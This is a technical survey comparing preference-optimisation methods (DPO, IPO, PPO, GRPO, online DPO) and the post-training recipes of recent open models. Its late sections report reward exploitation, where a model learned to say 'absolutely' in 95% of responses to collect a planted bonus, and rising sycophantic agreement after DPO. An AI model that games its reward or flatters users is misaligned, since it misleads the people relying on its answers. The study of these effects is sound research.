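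Shirali and colleagues can approximately correct DPO's objective if each label comes with a second one from the same person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work that uses ternary feedback because binary labels can't always separate groups with different preferences. Some disagreement may not reflect different preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers how forcing people to choose can hide answers other than a simple preference for one response.

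### Putting a bound on the reward

A developer can restrict an explicit reward model before any policy exists, for example by clipping its scores, penalising it for using many features or choosing a smaller network. In DPO, the implicit reward class depends on the policy network, the reference policy and $\beta$, so restricting the reward also restricts the policy.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that a bound matters when response $y$ always beats $y'$, because no finite gap then minimises the DPO loss. Training therefore pushes $\pi(y)/\pi(y')$ towards infinity at any $\beta$, however strong the regularisation is meant to be. One-sided results are also common in small datasets, because a response with an 80% chance of winning each comparison wins five out of five about a third of the time.

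If a reward model's scores lie between 0 and 1, stage two can't move the policy that far:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

The inequality holds because $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, which is at least 1 when rewards can't be negative. At $\beta = 1$, no response can become more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about 22,000 times, which barely constrains the policy.

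The bound also limits how strong a preference the reward model can represent. Under Bradley-Terry, rewards between 0 and 1 can't predict a win rate above 73%. A developer can instead fit the model without a bound and rescale its scores afterwards, but this changes the effective $\beta$.

An unbounded reward model has the same problem with one-sided labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models do better in practice because regularisation leaves them underfitted, which keeps their scores finite. They acknowledge that developers can also stop DPO training early, so the size of this advantage depends on how each method is trained.

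### How IPO responds

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own solution is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gopalan and colleagues tested against DPO. IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability of winning. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the dataset's responses, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ \mu)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

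Here $P(y \succ \mu)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. It always lies between 0 and 1, so the $e^{1/\beta}$ limit applies. IPO doesn't need a reward model or reinforcement learning, because a squared loss on the recorded pairs has the same optimum:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

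On a one-sided pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas IPO has a finite target. If one of two responses always wins and the reference makes them equally likely, IPO gives the winner a probability of 51% at $\beta = 10$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. When people give conflicting labels on the same pair, the targets partly cancel. If one response wins 73% of comparisons, IPO's target gap is $0.23/\beta$ instead of $0.5/\beta$.

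Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three responses with one label per pair, where A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO learned to always produce A at every $\beta$ they tried. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, the IPO optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23%. These policies had a separate parameter for each response, so the test is only weak evidence of how quickly a language model would start to always produce one response.

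IPO still gives each response a single score, the Borda count. In the cyclic example, every response beats a random alternative half the time, so IPO also returns the reference policy. In the pooled example, it favours medium summaries for the same reason DPO does.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report one case in which IPO and DPO selected different responses. Three responses form a preference cycle, and a fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO selected the fourth response, but DPO selected one that beats another member of the cycle 99% of the time. DPO's selection can't be its optimum if people compare all pairs equally often, because the fourth response has the highest Borda count. Uneven sampling or incomplete training may explain the result.

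IPO changes the objective even when Bradley-Terry is correct. For three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, DPO's optimal policy gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while IPO's gives them 40%, 33% and 27%. Setting IPO's $\beta$ to about 0.2 would make the two policies match, but only because these rewards are evenly spaced. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO uses the same target margin for every recorded pair, which is too high for close pairs and too low for clear ones.

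### When the link function is unknown

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the reward but replaces the sigmoid with an unknown function $\Phi$ that never decreases, so the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is $\Phi(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. This can explain the case in which A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time but A beats C only 80% of the time. It can't explain a cycle, because raising a response's reward can never lower its chance of winning. It also assumes that the same $\Phi$ applies to every pair, which is generally false when raters have different rewards.

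The comparisons still determine the relative sizes of reward gaps. If A beats B as often as B beats C, and the link $\Phi$ is strictly increasing, the two gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large as either. The scale remains unknown, because doubling every reward and stretching $\Phi$ to match would leave all the win rates unchanged. We can therefore learn the reward only up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt.

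That is enough to determine the policy if the developer chooses a KL budget instead of $\beta$. Doubling every reward and doubling $\beta$ gives the same policy, so the budget selects one policy regardless of the unit of reward. Kallus's guarantees require that the policy class contain this policy and that the comparisons cover the reference policy's responses and include enough different reward gaps. If the class is too small, each method may approach a different policy, and the theory doesn't limit how far that policy is from the optimum.

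PSPO finds the best non-decreasing link for each candidate policy. OSPO estimates the chance of winning at each implicit reward gap and uses that estimate in the loss. A third method compares pairs with other pairs, so it doesn't need to estimate the link. Its practical version, PoP-DPO, applies the logistic loss to the sum of two pairs' implicit reward gaps.

After training with any of them, an adjustment brings the policy within the KL budget. The exact adjustment raises the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to a power and rescales the probabilities of whole responses. Kallus approximates it by mixing the two models' token scores, which ignores how each token affects the possible continuations.

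In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus made the true link the average of two logistic curves and moved the two curves steadily apart, as if half the raters leaned towards the first response shown and half towards the second. All the methods did well when the curves coincided. As they separated, DPO's expected reward at a fixed KL budget fell, while OSPO did best throughout.

In a test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the sigmoid. The test used 5,000 prompts and generated the labels from a reward model's scores, so the true link was known. PSPO and OSPO were noisier than in the simulation, and PoP-DPO was the most stable of the new methods. With only four runs, the experiment gives a rough idea of the effect's direction but not a reliable estimate of its size.

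A developer could estimate an unknown link while fitting an explicit reward model as well as in direct training, although Kallus didn't test it with an explicit reward model.

### Three sources of error

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* separates the error caused by the failure of the Bradley-Terry model from the error caused by the limits of the network and the data. It measures excess loss, which is how much the average logistic loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that can treat every pair separately. The paper's upper bound on excess loss is the sum of three terms.

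| Error | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | No rewards explain the preferences | Neither a larger network nor more data |
| Approximation | The network can't express the reward closest to the preferences | A larger network |
| Estimation | The dataset is finite | More comparisons |

A larger network can also increase the estimation error, so reducing the approximation error this way may require more comparisons. The structural error depends on how far the log-odds are from adding up. For three responses, the triangle-curl is the average of

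$$\big[f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1)\big]^2$$

where $f^*(y,y')$ is the true log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$, and the three responses are independent draws from the distribution that produced the dataset. It is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds, and the structural term in the bound is one twenty-fourth of it.

In the cyclic example with uniform draws, the log-odds around the cycle add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08, and the triangle-curl is 0.96. The upper bound on the structural error is therefore 0.040. The excess loss at equal rewards is 0.038, counting the third of draws in which both responses are the same. A separate lower bound shows that some excess loss remains whenever the triangle-curl is positive, provided the true and predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

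These bounds apply to explicit reward models as much as to DPO. In the neural-network theorems, a network gives each response a score, and a formula turns the scores into a policy. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, as in stage one. A language model, however, produces the probabilities token by token, and the theorems don't cover how much harder that makes the approximation. The theorems also require finite log-odds, which excludes a response that always wins.

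Contextual preference accuracy is how often training shifts probability towards the preferred response relative to the other one. The paper shows that a policy's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$, so a small excess loss guarantees nearly optimal accuracy on pairs like those in the dataset.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the preferred response is more likely than the alternative. If the reference model gives the preferred response 9% and the alternative 91%, moving to 21% and 79% counts as a success. A tiny shift counts as much as a large one, and both responses can lose probability to a third response. In the earlier example where people compared only A and B, one policy produced C, the worst response, 99% of the time. That policy still had the best possible accuracy on the comparisons, because it made A more likely relative to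 B.

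## What direct comparisons of trained models show

Theory can't settle how large the differences are in models that people use, so researchers have trained the same language model both ways and compared the results. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and dialogue. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reported that PPO did better than DPO. Ivison and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), also found PPO slightly better when both methods used the same preference data, though improving the data helped more than switching methods. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that online training clearly outperformed offline training, and that the coverage and quality of the offline data didn't fully explain the gap.

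### What changes besides the objective

If PPO beats offline DPO, the reward model may not be the only reason. The PPO run also trained on its own fresh responses, and it may have had extra prompts, more computing power or more careful tuning. The reward model can also bring in outside information, because researchers often download one that another team trained on a separate set of comparisons not used in the DPO run.

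*DDO-RM* (2026) introduces a method that learns a reward model first, and benchmarks it against DPO. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is uneven because only its own method uses a reward model. It proposes a fairer baseline, PPO with the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses.

| Training run | Who writes the responses | Who labels them |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on human comparisons | Often other models | People |
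| DPO on labelled samples | The starting model | Reward model |
| Online DPO | The current policy | Reward model |
| PPO or GRPO | The current policy | Reward model |

PPO and ordinary DPO differ in every way that separates the first row from the last. Online DPO helps to isolate these differences. If it does as well as PPO with the same reward model, the reinforcement learning objective didn't cause PPO's lead. If it does much better than DPO trained on labelled samples from the starting model, fresh responses matter even when the reward model stays the same.

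Only the difference between the first two rows bears directly on reward modelling, and those rows usually differ in their responses as well as their labels. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation runs, moving from the first row to the second added about 6 points, or 2 when the original comparisons also used the starting model's summaries.

### Online DPO and GRPO with one reward model

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the clearest test of the remaining steps, starting every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For chat, they used 1,000 real user prompts and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM-8B. The offline run also used the reward model's labels, but the labeled responses came from the starting model.

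In separate maths runs, a program compared each final answer with a reference answer, so there was no learned reward. Again, $s$ is the number of updates before the current policy starts generating the responses.

| Training | Chat: AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 judge) | Chat: Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) | Maths: Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
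| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | unstable | unstable | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 49.8 | not run |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

On both chat benchmarks, a little over half of online DPO's total gain comes from switching from offline to online training. Both runs use the same reward model, so its accuracy alone can't explain that part of the gain. The maths runs are stronger evidence, because a program labels the answers and there is no reward model whose generalisation could help. Online DPO still beats offline DPO there by 5 points.

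The reward model still matters in the chat runs, because people couldn't label thousands of new responses during training. Some of the apparent advantage of reward modelling may therefore come from having an automatic labeller that can keep up with training. A language model acting as a judge could do the same job.

Changing the objective has a smaller and less consistent effect. Online DPO is 7.9 points ahead of GRPO on AlpacaEval and 3.9 points behind it on Arena-Hard. The reported margins of error are too small to explain either difference, but they cover only uncertainty in the evaluation, not variation between training runs. On Math500, the two methods are within 1 point of each other.

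In the maths experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, semi-online DPO did as well as GRPO. This also weakens the common advice, given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, to use classic RLHF for complex reasoning and DPO for well-defined tasks on a small budget. The survey recommends this partly because DPO judges a long chain of reasoning as a whole, but GRPO as run in these experiments also gives each response a single score. The survey's contrast is mainly between online and offline training.

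It is less clear how often the responses need refreshing. At $s = 10$, the current policy replaces the one generating responses about three times in each pass through the chat prompts. This nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard it closed well under half of the gap between offline and online training. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the semi-online and online results as similar, which fits the maths runs better than the chat runs.

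Some DPO runs also updated the reference policy whenever they updated the generator, so fresh data may not be the only thing that changed. The penalty then pulls the policy towards a recent copy of itself, so the policy can end up much further from the starting model than a fixed reference would allow. In online maths training with a fixed reference, however, responses sometimes became very short and accuracy fell. Many DPO runs also diverged suddenly until an optimiser setting was changed, and without that change it would have been easy to conclude that online DPO doesn't work.

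Learned rewards and automatic checks had different effects on the model. Online DPO on chat alone, using a learned reward, lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on maths alone, using automatic checks, raised it to 58.7 but raised Arena-Hard only from 27.8 to 34.9. A run that mixed both kinds of prompt, each with its own kind of reward, reached 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard. Training on one task after the other gave a final Math500 score of 33.3 when maths came first and 54.7 when chat came first.

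### Three objectives on four starting models

In a second study covering more models, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) mainly tested whether models chat better if they reason before answering. In the process, they trained four models with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same 8-billion-parameter reward model and the same 7,560 prompts. All four models had first had supervised fine-tuning on about 6,000 responses from Gemini.

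They call their DPO "on-policy", but it is offline by Lanchantin and colleagues' definition because the starting model generated all the responses before training. The runs are otherwise unusually well matched. DPO used about 60,500 generated responses, and PPO and GRPO each used about 61,400. If each prompt supplied one pair, DPO made 118 updates and the other two made 120 each.

The table gives results for the model versions that answer without reasoning first. The chat score is the average of three benchmarks, one of which can give negative scores. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response follows instructions such as avoiding commas.

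| Starting model or measure | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chat | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chat | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Average, chat | 13.7 | 21.4 | 29.4 | 32.7 |
| Average, IFEval | 57.4 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |

PPO and GRPO beat DPO on chat for all four models, both with and without reasoning before the answer. Since the three methods share a reward model, this is evidence that fresh samples, the reinforcement learning objectives, or both improve results. An online DPO run would have helped separate the two effects. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, online DPO closed most or all of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO.

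The penalties also differ, though it's hard to say which method this favors. Bhaskar and colleagues set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1 and the KL coefficient for PPO and GRPO to 0.001. The reward model's scores have a standard deviation of about 13.6, so a coefficient of 0.001 restrains the policy very little. DPO's penalty also restrains the policy little here, because the labels are one-sided. In both cases, the number of updates probably limited the policy more than the penalty did.

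On IFEval, the methods rank in almost the reverse order. DPO left the average score unchanged, while PPO lowered it by about 4 points and GRPO by 7.5. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was an exception and improved slightly with every method. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drops to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response follows a specific instruction. If they are right, the methods that raised the learned reward most effectively also lost the most on a skill that the reward measures poorly.

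One experiment tested this kind of exploitation directly by adding a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward for any response containing the word "absolutely". The model that answers without reasoning used the word in 3% of responses after 40 training steps, 19% after 70 and 95% after 100. A pair-based method would also learn from a faulty label, but an online method keeps producing new responses that earn the bonus.

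The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can matter as much as the choice between the two approaches. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model without supervised fine-tuning first, its chat score went from −19.8 to 0.9 with DPO, to −22.0 with PPO and to 23.5 with GRPO. DPO beat PPO by about 23 points and trailed GRPO by about the same amount, so a study that included only one of those two algorithms could have favored either approach.

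Neither this study nor Lanchantin and colleagues' trained DPO on the human comparisons used to train its reward model. Both therefore measure what a policy gains from fresh responses and a particular objective once a reward model exists, not what it gains from learning the reward first.

### How recent open models combine the methods

Developers of open models have mostly combined the two approaches. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* traces how post-training recipes have changed. It is a conversation between Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo at the Allen Institute for AI. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds in which a reward model selected the best of several samples for supervised fine-tuning, and DPO followed. No stage used online reinforcement learning.

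The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 (2024) simplified this to supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Lambert says the team did so because it wanted to beat Llama 3's results but couldn't expand its staff to run such a complicated process. Olmo 2 reused the recipe, and Olmo 3 extended it to models that reason before answering.

| Model | Main stages after pretraining | Where preferences come from |
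|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Repeated rounds of fine-tuning on selected samples, then DPO | Reward model and DPO pairs |
| Tülu 3 | Fine-tuning, DPO, RL with automatic checks | Language-model judge |
| Olmo 3 Think | Fine-tuning, DPO, RL with automatic checks and a judge | Pairs from a strong and a weak model; judge |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | RL with automatic checks, then RLHF | Learned generative reward model |

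*Olmo 3* (2025) trained its reasoning model in a DPO stage on pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. No human or judge model compared the responses, so the labels reflect the difference between the two models rather than human judgment. The team chose this method partly because labelling by a judge model works best with responses from many different models, and few open models showed their reasoning.

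In an ablation, a 7-billion-parameter development model started with an average of 70.3 over ten benchmarks. More supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the weak ones, raised it to 72.9. The team concludes that the contrast between good and bad responses was still useful after imitation had stopped helping.

A second ablation tested whether DPO was still worth doing before reinforcement learning.

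| Training | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO and RL | 74.1 |

DPO gave the reinforcement learning stage a better starting point, which raised the final score by 2.2 points. But the full recipe also had an extra round of training and extra data from Qwen3-32B, and each figure comes from a single evaluation run. The reinforcement learning also differs from the second stage of the two-stage pipeline. Programs check answers in maths, code and instruction following, an off-the-shelf language model grades chat responses, and there is no KL penalty. The ablation therefore can't show whether DPO beats a reward model trained on the same pairs.

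Saving compute is one reason to get as much as possible from DPO first. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning run used 20 groups of GPUs to generate responses and 8 to train on them, and the training GPUs still spent 75% of their time waiting.

Reinforcement learning after DPO can also reverse part of DPO's gain on one benchmark while adding to it on another. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose at both stages, from 74.4% to 86.6% and then to 93.4%. *Olmo 3* found that when models were trained only on checkable instructions, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Adding other domains to the training, with a judge for chat, prevented the decline in AlpacaEval scores.

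Training on pairs without human labels can also produce unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agrees with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on strong-and-weak pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs judged by a GPT model.

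NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models instead use a learned reward in the last stage of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training first on tasks with automatic checks, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of conversations. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, a language model that gives its judgment as text. The paper cites earlier work in which such models generalised better than ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models and were harder to exploit.

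*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter generative reward model to compare every pair of responses sampled for a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for a group of 16. Its developers ran RLHF only in the mode where the model reasons first. Including the mode without reasoning improved some benchmarks slightly, but instruction following fell so far that they couldn't fully recover the gains from an earlier training stage that used automatic checks.

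By mid-2026, several leading open recipes had moved to a different final step. For MiMo Flash V2, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers train separate specialists in fields such as maths and coding, then train one general model to match them on responses it generates itself. The loss is a reverse KL divergence, as in stage two of the pipeline, but the target is a specialist's token probabilities instead of a policy defined by a reward. Kimi K2.5's developers don't mention this step and describe joint reinforcement learning on text and images. GLM-5's developers use reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use, with distillation across the stages.

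DPO has disappeared from most of these recipes. Timbers says developers now usually include preferences in the reward during reinforcement learning. Lambert guesses that DPO mainly corrects problems left by supervised fine-tuning on other models' responses, as in Olmo 3, and that there are fewer problems to correct when a developer's own models produce the data. Lambert still expects DPO to help teams that are building a recipe from scratch with limited computing power. Timbers was struck by the gains from RLHF in Nemotron 3 Super, and suspects that developers made some of these changes more because of fashion than because of rigorous ablations.
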